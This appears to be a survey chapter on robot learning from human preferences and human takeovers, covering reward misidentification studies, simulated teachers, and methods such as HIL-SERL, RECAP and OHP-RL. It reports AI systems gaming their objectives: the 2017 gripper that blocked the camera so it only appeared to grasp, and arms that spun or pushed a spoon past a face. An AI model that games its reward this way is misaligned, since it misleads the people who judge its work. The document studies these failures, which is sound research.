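A simulated teacher answers instantly, so the number of answers it gives doesn't show how long a person would need. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected human answers for several simulated tasks and reported how long they took. One set of 100 answers about walking and hopping took between one and two hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per answer. Another set of 500 took at most ten minutes, or at most 1.2 seconds per answer, which is hardly enough time to watch two clips. Hejna and colleagues learned from the team that a single person had labelled one of the faster datasets using rules planned in advance, which may explain the speed. If a single rate is used to estimate how many hours a person would need to give a program's 10,000 answers, the estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

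Waiting for policies to train adds to the labeling time. In Hejna and Sadigh's test, the expert took about an hour to answer 400 queries, 100 for each of four door-closing policies training at once. This works out to about nine seconds per query, including pauses for training. A person training only one policy would spend a larger share of the session waiting.

People also answer differently from a program. Kim, Park and colleagues found that their own answers often differed from those computed from the task reward. In a maze, for example, a person considered which way the robot was heading, which was not a factor in the program's answers. Some older reward models did worse with human answers than with the program's, so a number of labels that is enough with a simulated teacher may be too few with a person.

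Existing data can greatly reduce the number of human answers needed. The same team used recorded human demonstrations of a simulated arm lifting a block and moving a can, and labelled 100 or 500 pairs of clips per dataset. The average success rate was 73% with an ordinary neural reward model, 75% with the team's own model, and 79% with the true reward. The demonstrations already contained successful motions, so the answers only had to help the policy choose among them.

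### What later work kept

Many newer robots start from a policy that can already do much of the task, so the label counts from this period are now mainly of historical interest, but several of the ideas lasted. Hejna and Sadigh kept PEBBLE's relabelling but dropped its exploration phase, which they found did little for manipulation because random movement rarely leads to a useful grasp. Metcalf and colleagues kept both the relabelling and the exploration phase.

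*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still builds on the contrastive objective and its assumption that people judge regret. Hejna and colleagues showed that direct preference optimisation is the special case of their contrastive method in which each clip lasts one step and both clips start from the same state. Researchers applied direct preference optimisation to deformable objects in 2026.

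## Accurate reward models that produced bad behaviour, 2017–2026

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained on people's judgments of video clips to grasp objects, using the same training loop that had taught Hopper, another simulated robot, to backflip. The grasping robot instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

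The reward model accurately predicted people's approval, but people approved of clips in which the robot appeared to grasp the object, whether or not it did. Testing the model on more answers would not have revealed the problem, because those answers would have come from people looking through the same camera. Collecting more of them would only have made the model's predictions more confident. The white lines added to the scene worked because they helped people judge depth and so give correct answers.

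### High test accuracy, low success

A reward model can also fail when every answer to its preference queries is correct. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Reward misidentification means learning a reward that predicts held-out preferences well but produces bad behaviour when a policy optimises it.

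The experiments used three main tasks. In the first, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the second, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in the third it scratches an itch on a person's arm. The robots and people were all simulated, and a program gave all the answers based on a known reward.

The team first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then replaced a share of its actions with random ones, at six levels from none to all, which gave them 324 trajectories. Comparing every pair produced 52,326 comparisons, and another 60 trajectories supplied 1,770 more for testing. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps.

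| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The scratching arm turned its last section in circles near the itch. The feeding arm moved the spoon towards the person's head and sometimes behind it.

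The 52,326 answers all concern the same 324 motions, so they contain less information than 52,326 independent answers would. These motions and the test motions all came from an expert, a random controller or a mixture of the two. The test accuracy therefore shows that the model could tell skilled attempts from clumsy ones. It is little evidence of how the model would judge a fast spin that no expert would perform and random actions would rarely produce.

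More comparisons helped with some tasks but not others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate for feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but for scratching only from zero to 1.3%.

### Was the optimiser at fault?

A policy can also do badly because reinforcement learning failed to find the behaviour that the reward favours. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. If reinforcement learning had failed, the policy trained on the true reward should have scored higher.

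In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 under the learned reward and −27 under the true reward, while the good policy scored 124 and 129. The optimiser had successfully optimised the learned reward, but that reward ranked the two policies in the wrong order. The same happened in the other two tasks.

HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, provides an example of optimiser failure. Its reward model reached 99.7% accuracy on held-out answers, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. This time the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, scoring the bad one at 191 and the good one at 816, so better training might have fixed the problem. Tien and colleagues think this reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed. Accuracy and success rate alone would not distinguish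 an optimiser failure from a reward model failure.

### How the spoon ended up behind the head

The error in the feeding task came from a measurement that was relevant to the task. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. Without its other terms, the true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like d, which keeps increasing as the spoon moves past the mouth.

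| Spoon position | d | True reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 cm in front | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | 10 | −10 | 10 |

In front of the face, the two formulas give the same difference in reward between any two positions, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same answers and has the same loss under both. Most of the recorded motions approached the mouth from the front, so few comparisons could show which formula was right. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy could get more reward by continuing past the mouth.

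Tien and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how the learned reward changed with d. The slope stayed nearly constant along the whole path, but it should have changed sign at the mouth.

### Irrelevant, hidden and complicated features

In the reaching task, the true reward depends on distance to the target and motor effort. The reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward. In the recorded motions, higher speed happened to coincide with slightly higher reward, and the model learned a small positive weight for speed.

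Suppose the reward model gives speed a weight of 0.01 per unit. At speeds of up to 10, this adds at most 0.1 to the reward, which hardly affects the ranking of recorded motions. A policy that spins at 1,000 gets 10 extra points at every step, which could outweigh the penalty for missing the target. Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved performance on the reaching task, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them did not help on the feeding task, because the main error involved the spoon's position, a feature the model needed.

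The reward model can also lack information that the person uses. When Tien and colleagues hid the food particles from the reward model, the robot's feeding success rate fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the task was possible without that information.

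On the same task, with the food visible and all the relevant features available, the policy trained on the learned reward reached 97.3% in this experiment and 60.3% in the main one. This large gap suggests that the severity of the failure depends heavily on the details of training, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often preference learning fails at feeding.

Scratching was hard for a different reason. A successful scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, move a minimum distance from its last point of contact and press without too much force. The model had all of these measurements but did not learn to combine them, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant features. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input, "scratched", that indicated whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. This supports the earlier approach of designing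 good features by hand, but it means that someone already had to know how to detect success.

### Wrong answers

Real people also make mistakes, which a perfect simulated teacher does not. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated teachers with various human weaknesses and tested preference learning on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. The teachers build on the Bradley–Terry model, with each clip's total reward replaced by βS. As in the pizza study, β measures how consistently the teacher chooses the better option, and S is a weighted total:

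$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t$$

Here H is the clip length, r_t is the true reward at step t, and γ controls how much the teacher forgets. The team changed one setting at a time.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Noisy | Chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, with β = 1 |
| Careless | Picks the better clip, then reverses 10% of answers |
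| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip, with γ = 0.9 |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Calls the clips equal when their rewards are close |

The noisy teacher makes most of its mistakes on close calls, while the careless teacher is as likely to get an obvious case wrong as a close one. The short-sighted teacher gives the first step of a 25-step clip only 8% as much weight as the last, so it might overlook a collision early in the motion.

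Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method worked fairly well when the answers were correct but often did poorly with the noisy and careless teachers. On one walking task, they also trained the reward model as if each answer were only 95% certain, much like the 2017 work's allowance for random answers, but this made little difference. For the simulated four-legged robot, letting teachers skip pairs or declare ties gave better results than forcing a choice every time.

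Tien and colleagues used versions of these teachers with fixed sets of recordings, and the policies got much worse while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models that predicted 99.5% of held-out answers correctly led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and predicted 98.5% correctly. The noisy teacher had answered fewer than 3% of comparisons wrongly, because most of the recorded motions differed clearly in quality.

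They also measured the distance between each learned feeding reward and the true one, where zero means the two are equivalent. On the recorded motions, the reward learned from noisy answers was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers (0.136 versus 0.165). On the situations that the policies reached during training, it was further away (0.164 versus 0.130), so choosing a reward model by its fit to the recordings would have favoured the worse one.

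Letting the teacher skip poor pairs hurt performance in this study, although it had helped the four-legged robot in B-Pref. This may be because a fixed dataset loses its examples of bad behaviour when the teacher skips them, whereas B-Pref's robots kept producing new clips.

B-Pref's simulated teachers reproduce only some human errors. Most of their mistakes are random, so the mistakes partly cancel out over many answers. None of the teachers judges from a camera view that can hide part of the scene. The people watching the 2017 gripper all saw the same misleading view, so their mistakes would not have cancelled out. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy preferences, still used simulated teachers of this kind.

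### Do people add up rewards?

All of these simulated teachers compare clips by the reward collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is regret, the assumption that Hejna and colleagues later built into contrastive preference learning:

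$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

V*(s) is the highest total reward the robot can expect from state s. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. If actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is V* of its first state minus the sum of the reward collected during the clip and V* of its final state.

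One example compares two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is already heading for the wall but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty, so it has the higher summed reward, 0 compared with −5. But the car started with a value of 0 and ended with a value of −100, so its regret is 100. The second car started with a value of −5, because a scrape was the best possible outcome, and received a reward of −5, so its regret is zero. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

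Knox and colleagues also show that comparing clips by summed reward can cause serious trouble in tasks that end when the robot succeeds. Adding two points to every step does not change comparisons between clips of equal length. But in a handover, a robot that loses one point per step should finish quickly, while one that gains a point per step should hold on to the object for as long as possible. People's answers to the comparisons fit both rewards equally well. Regret distinguishes between the two because the extra points change which actions are best.

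A test of whether regret or summed reward better predicts people's preferences used 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online. The participants watched a delivery van move around a grid, where it could reach its destination, pick up coins or hit a sheep. They had already learned what each event was worth in dollars and practised driving the van. Regret predicted their answers better, but both models left a lot unexplained. The average loss was 0.57 with regret, 0.62 with summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means that the geometric mean probability given to the answers people chose was about 57%, 54% and 50% respectively.

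With small sets of these answers, regret led to near-optimal policies more often. With larger sets, both approaches always reached near-optimal performance, though regret usually performed slightly better. The study involved real people but no robot, and the van's movements were completely predictable. The regret approach also relies on people being able to recognise a good decision, which may be difficult when they watch an arm with seven joints.

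Regret is harder to compute than summed reward, because the program must work out the best behaviour under a reward it is still learning. Knox and colleagues approximated it using a set of policies trained in advance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler and much existing research uses it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer according to regret but the program treats their answers as based on summed reward.

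This mismatch cannot explain the failures in the feeding and scratching tasks, because the simulated teacher in those tasks compared summed rewards, exactly as the reward model assumed. When real people do the teaching, a wrong model of human judgement could add to the problems that Tien and colleagues found.

### Penalties and fresh questions

The bad policies had reached situations missing from the recordings, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising unfamiliar behaviour. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the recorded states and actions from those a policy reached during reinforcement learning. The policy then lost reward in proportion to how unfamiliar the discriminator scored its behaviour. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10.

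Tien and colleagues penalised the policy when a discriminator scored its behaviour as unlike the recordings. None of the penalties they tried helped, and the results got worse. The discriminator was fixed while the new policy trained. It had learned to recognise particular departures from the recordings, but the policy could find others that it wrongly scored as familiar. The penalty therefore gave the policy a second learned function whose errors it could exploit. Tien and colleagues still expect that another form of penalty could work. A natural next test would be to keep retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest behaviour.

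Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's behaviour during training, as the 2017 training loop did. For the feeding robot, a single comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would contradict the signed-distance reward. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and then updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

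They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and it does not rule out benefits from asking about new behaviour during training. PEBBLE did so throughout training and, with perfect answers, learned several manipulation tasks. In B-Pref, PEBBLE's learned reward followed the true one reasonably well for sweeping an object into a hole. But each correction covers only mistakes the policy has already made, and further training can lead it to new ones.

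On a physical robot, someone would also have to let those mistakes happen. In the feeding task, the arm would have to move its spoon past a person's face to produce the useful comparison. A dummy or a simulator could replace the person, but either would introduce new differences from real feeding.

### Asking people for their reasons

A comparison shows which attempt was better, but a person can often say why. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) quotes one of the researchers behind the 2017 method suggesting richer feedback, such as language. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that accepts reasons written in ordinary language. Earlier feature queries made people choose from a fixed list.

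A language model converts each reason into a list of numbers ψ and the description of the task into another list, θ. A second network, the only one that learns, converts the trajectory into a list φ. The reward is the product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

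Multiplying each part by θ gives a reward for the stated reason and a reward for everything else. Training requires the first reward to explain the person's choice. In the stricter version of the method, the second reward must be equal for both trajectories. The looser version only encourages the first reward to account for more of the preference than the second. Another term keeps the stated reason from determining the whole reward.

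Suppose a person always prefers a robot to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger one is always red. The first number in φ reflects size, the second reflects colour, and θ is (1, 1). The large red cube has φ = (2, 3) and the small blue one has φ = (1, 0), so their rewards are 5 and 1. This fits the person's choices, but if the colours are swapped, the small red cube scores higher than the large blue one, 4 to 2. If the reason is "the cube is larger" and ψ is (1, 0), the strict version adds a penalty of 3² = 9 because the cubes differ by 3 in the second number. Training pushes that difference towards zero, so that size determines which cube scores higher.

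Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. They fixed the colour of the larger cube for each task during training, then reversed it for testing. The table shows how often reward models trained on two tasks together ranked trajectories correctly after the reversal.

| Input and task | Ordinary preference model | ReCouPLe, strict version |
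|---|---:|---:|
| Object measurements, picking | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Object measurements, placing | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Camera images, picking | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Camera images, pushing | 67.3% | 98.7% |

With camera images, the ordinary model scored 16.7%, far below chance, which suggests that it had learned to look for the colour. On the original colours, it was right 87% of the time. When the models trained on measurements from all four tasks, however, ReCouPLe's strict version scored 86.0% on pulling, below the ordinary model's 90.7%.

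Giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was enough to raise accuracy on picking to 78.3%. Using 16 paraphrases gave 86.7%, slightly better than repeating one sentence. This makes the method more practical, since few people would want to explain thousands of choices in the same words.

The gains were smaller on a new task. After training on three pushing and lifting tasks, the ordinary model ranked 54.7% of pairs correctly for picking up an object and placing it, and the strict version of ReCouPLe ranked 66.3% correctly. The strict version was still far from dependable, since it got a third of comparisons wrong. Policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards also did better, succeeding up to twice as often as the alternatives.

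The experiments used simulated robots, and a program stood in for people. For the cubes, the program always picked the trajectory with the larger cube and gave the correct reason. For the other tasks, it calculated how much each part of the true reward had contributed to the preference and was more likely to name the parts that had contributed more. A person might give a vague reason, mention only the last thing they noticed or not know why one motion felt better. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect, and say that the method needs testing on real robots.

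The policies also learned from existing recordings instead of exploring, so they had less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward than the policies in the feeding and scratching study. Even a correct reason can be too imprecise. "The spoon is closer to the mouth" names the right feature for feeding, but while the spoon is in front of the face, this description fits both signed and absolute distance. The people who watched the 2017 gripper could also have given a false reason for preferring a clip, such as "because it is holding the object".

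### How far this applies to physical robots

If two rewards agree on every recorded motion, comparisons of those motions cannot tell them apart, whether the arm is real or simulated. A related problem affected the physical Fetch robot that learned from demonstrations alone and often stayed still to avoid an obstacle.

The success rates are much less likely to carry over to physical robots. A robot cannot easily train for a million steps, so it has fewer chances to find errors in its reward. Speed limits would also rule out the fastest spinning. Training in simulation and then moving the policy to hardware removes the limit on training, because the policy can optimise against the learned reward for as long as the researchers like.

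Other conditions are likely to be worse on hardware. A simulator gives the exact amount of food in the mouth, but the spoon or the person's hand may block a real camera's view of it. In simulation, losing this information alone reduced success to 4%. Real people also make mistakes that the simulated teachers did not, and the robot's movements may change how they view the task.

The most useful test in the feeding study compared the two policies under both the learned and the true reward. A team that trains a physical robot from preferences usually has no true reward, so it has to examine the behaviour directly. For a feeding robot, the team could run the trained policy on a dummy with a force sensor, weigh the food that reaches the mouth and film from an angle not used in training.

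## Human takeovers while the robot learns, 2017–2026

A person watching a feeding robot can stop the spoon before it passes the face and guide it back to the mouth. This gives the robot an example of what to do where it started to go wrong, without letting the mistake happen. Researchers first used such corrections to adjust a robot's reward or to give it examples to imitate. Later systems combined them with reinforcement learning, so the robot could also learn from what it did without help.

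### Learning from a push

When someone pushes a robot arm, the controller can give way, pause or move out of reach, but a robot that learns nothing from the push will repeat the unwanted motion on the next attempt. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) therefore used pushes as evidence of what the person wanted. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) continued this work on robots that update their objective as they operate.

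According to Mehta and Losey (2022), such methods assume that a person who makes the effort to push the arm thinks the new motion is better, so the robot gives that motion a higher reward than the one it had planned. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the robot can change the weights by the difference between the two motions' features, as in coactive learning.

This also changes the weights of features the person did not care about. Someone twisting the robot's arm to straighten a chair leg may move the arm away from the chair only to make room, but the robot also learns to keep its distance. Bajcsy and colleagues' follow-up, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), limits this side effect by updating one feature per correction.

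The robot also has to respond quickly. Mehta and Losey compute the new path by constrained optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, because trial and error takes time and may be unsafe while someone is holding the arm.

### Copying the corrections

A correction can also train the policy directly, as an example of the right action. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person watches the policy run and takes over when it drifts towards an unsafe state. "HG" stands for "human-gated" because the person decides when to step in, whereas in the original DAgger the algorithm queries the expert. The program adds the person's actions to its training data and refits the policy. These examples come from states the policy reached, so they cover mistakes that the original demonstrations missed.

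HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did on its own, including the parts that went well. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, kept the good parts in a method called CEILing. The policy first learns from ten demonstrations. It then runs the arm while a person holds a gamepad, and training continues in the background. Each recorded step has a weight q in the loss

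$$L=-q\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

so a higher weight makes the policy more likely to repeat that action. The weight is 1 if the person does nothing and 0 while the person has marked the behaviour as bad with a button. For corrected steps, it equals the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones. With 900 uncorrected steps and 100 corrected ones, each correction counts nine times, which gives the two groups equal influence if the person has marked nothing as bad.

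Twelve people trained a simulated arm on four tasks after five minutes of practice with the controls. CEILing's policies succeeded in 90% to 94% of test runs on average, compared with 66% to 80% for HG-DAgger. Policies trained using only the button to mark behaviour as good or bad succeeded in 32% to 81%, partly because people pressed it slightly too early or too late. All participants said the button helped when they could not correct the robot effectively, for instance if the arm had knocked the object off the table or twisted its gripper into a position that was hard to undo by remote control.

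Chisari and colleagues then trained a physical Franka arm for 100 attempts per task and tested each policy 50 times. The training times include the time spent resetting the objects.

| Task | Imitation of 100 demonstrations | HG-DAgger | CEILing | CEILing training time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach | 96% | 72% | 98% | 18 min |
| Push a box | 60% | 72% | 78% | 41 min |
| Pick up a cube | 28% | 90% | 98% | 36 min |
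| Pull a plug | 58% | 74% | 80% | 41 min |

People corrected between 3% and 16% of the steps in the CEILing runs. CEILing beat HG-DAgger largely because it kept the robot's own good actions. A rival method that keeps every uncorrected step, good or bad, did as well as CEILing at pushing the box and had one fewer success in 50 attempts at pulling the plug. The button made a clearer difference in the simulated study, particularly for less skilled teachers.

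### What imitation cannot exceed

Imitation trains a policy to act like its teacher. If the teacher takes eight seconds to insert a part, nothing in the training pushes the policy to do it in five, and if the teacher's corrections are clumsy, the policy learns to be clumsy too. Dropping the worst actions helps, but the policy still learns only from recorded behaviour, so training never tests whether a different action would have worked better.

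Giving a robot more demonstrations of the same kind may not improve its performance. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to flip an object in a pan. It succeeded 47% of the time after imitating 20 demonstrations and 46% of the time after imitating 200.

### HIL-SERL: takeovers with a task reward

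Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, keeps the takeovers but trains the policy on whether it completes the task. A classifier uses camera images to assign a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. To collect its training data, a person steers the robot through the task about ten times, which yields roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure in about five minutes. The classifier usually exceeds 95% accuracy on test data, but a policy could exploit the remaining errors, so the team collected extra examples of false positives and false negatives where necessary.

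Next, the person gives 20 to 30 complete demonstrations, which the program stores in one buffer. A second buffer holds the robot's experience during training. Each update draws half its data from each buffer. The algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that a person or an older version of the policy took.

The update trains two networks. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in state s. Training moves this estimate towards

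$$r+\gamma Q(s',a')$$

where r is the reward at this step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic scores highly. Because γ is below 1, early success is worth more than late success. With γ at 0.98, success 50 steps away is worth 0.36 and success 25 steps away is worth 0.60, so the policy can learn to work faster than its teacher.

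The person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is heading toward failure. Actions from takeovers go into both buffers, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success early in training, because this makes the critic overestimate how well the robot is doing. Takeovers become shorter and rarer as the policy improves.

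The team trained policies for 12 tasks and tested each policy 100 times, and every trial succeeded. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours, except for fitting a timing belt with two arms, which took six. The table compares some of these policies with HG-DAgger, which had the same number of attempts and roughly as many takeovers.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger success | HG-DAgger task time | HIL-SERL task time |
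|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

One hundred successes in 100 runs is far stronger evidence than most robot studies offer, though it is still compatible with a true success rate of 96.4%. The team also chained three policies to assemble a complete IKEA shelf, succeeding in all 10 trials with up to two attempts allowed at each stage.

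Takeovers were essential for some tasks and unnecessary for others. When the robot had 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, while the pan-flipping policy still reached 100%. For whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the team used 30 demonstrations and no takeovers. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks tested this way.

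### π∗0.6: corrections for a pretrained robot model

HIL-SERL trains a separate small policy for each task. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence instead improved a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. In their training method, RECAP, the robot attempts a task many times, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert takes over during some of them. The team then retrains the model on all the data for that task and can repeat the cycle.

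A value function, V, estimates from the camera images how many steps remain until success. The reward is −1 per step, zero at a successful finish and a large penalty for failure, so a value of −100 means about 100 steps to go. (The team rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0.) To judge an action, the program checks whether the robot has made more progress than expected after N steps:

$$A=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}r_{t+k}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

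Here o is what the robot observes, and A is the advantage. Suppose the estimate is 100 steps to go and falls to 80 after ten steps. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot did 20 steps' worth of work in ten. If the estimate instead rises to 105 because the robot dropped a shirt, the advantage is −10 − 105 + 100 = −15.

The program compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds a text label, "positive" or "negative", to the model's input. The model learns to reproduce both good and bad actions, each under its own label. When the model runs on the robot, the team always supplies the positive label, so it produces actions associated with better progress. Amin and colleagues call this advantage conditioning. Imitation weighted by reward largely ignores poor actions. With the same data on a T-shirt-folding task, it reached a reasonable success rate but folded much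 more slowly than advantage conditioning.

RECAP labels every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that experts cannot guarantee consistent quality and that taking over disrupts the robot's motion. RECAP therefore trains on clumsy corrections as if they were good. Amin and colleagues rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own attempts to improve finer points such as speed.

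The team tested the model on a pair of arms that folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on most of these tasks, but not when folding a wider variety of clothes. For that task and espresso making, training on data from the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Box assembly took two rounds of training, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers. Output fell after the first round but was twice the starting level after the second.

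Takeovers cannot explain all of these gains. The T-shirt policy improved its output by 50% over two rounds without corrections. In another test, the team set a shirt down in a position that often made the robot fold it with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts raised the success rate to 97%, again without corrections. The team did not compare box assembly or espresso with and without takeovers, so it is unknown how much takeovers contributed to those tasks.

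Amin and colleagues also report running the espresso robot for 13 hours and a laundry-folding robot in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. Another robot assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs show that the policies can keep working outside short tests, but they don't show how often the policies make mistakes. At a 90% success rate and the test's limit of 200 seconds per drink, a robot would fail about once every half hour. People still had to reset the scene and label the attempts during training.

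Other teams have combined takeovers with pretrained robot models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions HAPO, which uses interventions to steer a model away from poor motions, and ConRFT, which combines imitation with a learned critic. It criticizes such methods for training the robot on an entire task at once instead of separating its stages, and for not explicitly handling visual changes.

### OHP-RL: preferring the human action

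HIL-SERL stores the person's action but makes no direct use of the action the robot was about to take. When a person takes over, *OHP-RL* saves both, marking the human action a_p as preferred and the policy's proposed action a_w as rejected. The human action is also used for ordinary reinforcement learning because the robot carried it out, while the rejected action is used only for the comparison.

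The comparison adds a second term to the policy's loss:

$$L_{\text{pref}}=\beta(s)\left(\lVert a-a_p\rVert-\lVert a-a_w\rVert\right)$$

where a is the action the policy would take now. Lowering this loss moves the policy towards the human action and away from the rejected one. The gate β(s) sets the strength of that pull in each state. In states where a person took over, its training target is

$$\beta_{\text{target}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,a))}}$$

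the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the critic's values. If the critic gives the human action 0.8 and the current policy's action 0.3, the difference is 0.5 and the target is 0.62. In states where the person did not step in, training pushes the gate towards zero.

The gate is meant to fade as the policy catches up with the person, but it fades slowly. The target is still 0.5 when the two actions have equal values. Because the task gives a single reward of 1, the expected rewards of the two actions can differ by at most 1, so accurate values would keep the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. Critic errors and the algorithm's bonus for varied actions can widen this range somewhat.

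The researchers tested OHP-RL on a Franka arm with three tasks: pressing a bell from above without tipping it over, pushing a ball, and moving a sandbag that changes shape as the gripper lifts it. Besides HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL, they tried three methods that use takeovers differently. SiLRI keeps the policy close to a second policy that imitates the takeovers, HACO learns from takeovers without using the task reward, and PVP, which they modified for these tasks, passes the comparisons to the critic. The table gives success rates after training, with nobody intervening.

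| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The clearest improvement is on the ball task. On the sandbag, OHP-RL leads SiLRI by only two percentage points, or one run in 50. The paper shows intervention rates only as curves over training. OHP-RL's curves fall on all three tasks, and on the bell task it needed fewer takeovers than the other methods throughout.

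The evidence for the logistic formula itself is weaker. On the bell task, the researchers replaced the gate's target with a constant 0.5 and still got 100% success, although the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. A gate fixed at 0.5 in every state reached only 76%. The gate's ability to vary between states therefore seems to matter, while the value difference mainly made the robot faster. The researchers ran this test only on their easiest task.

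### PACT: less credit for the actions before a takeover

In HIL-SERL, a person can rescue a failing attempt and the robot still gets its reward. The critic then passes some of the credit back to the actions that made the rescue necessary. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* introduces PACT, a method that reduces this credit.

PACT first finds where the robot's attempt went wrong. Before reinforcement learning begins, a small network learns from 20 demonstrations to predict task progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After a successful attempt that included a takeover, the program looks for a point before the takeover where predicted progress dropped by more than 0.045 within four steps. The poor segment runs from that point until progress recovers or the person takes over.

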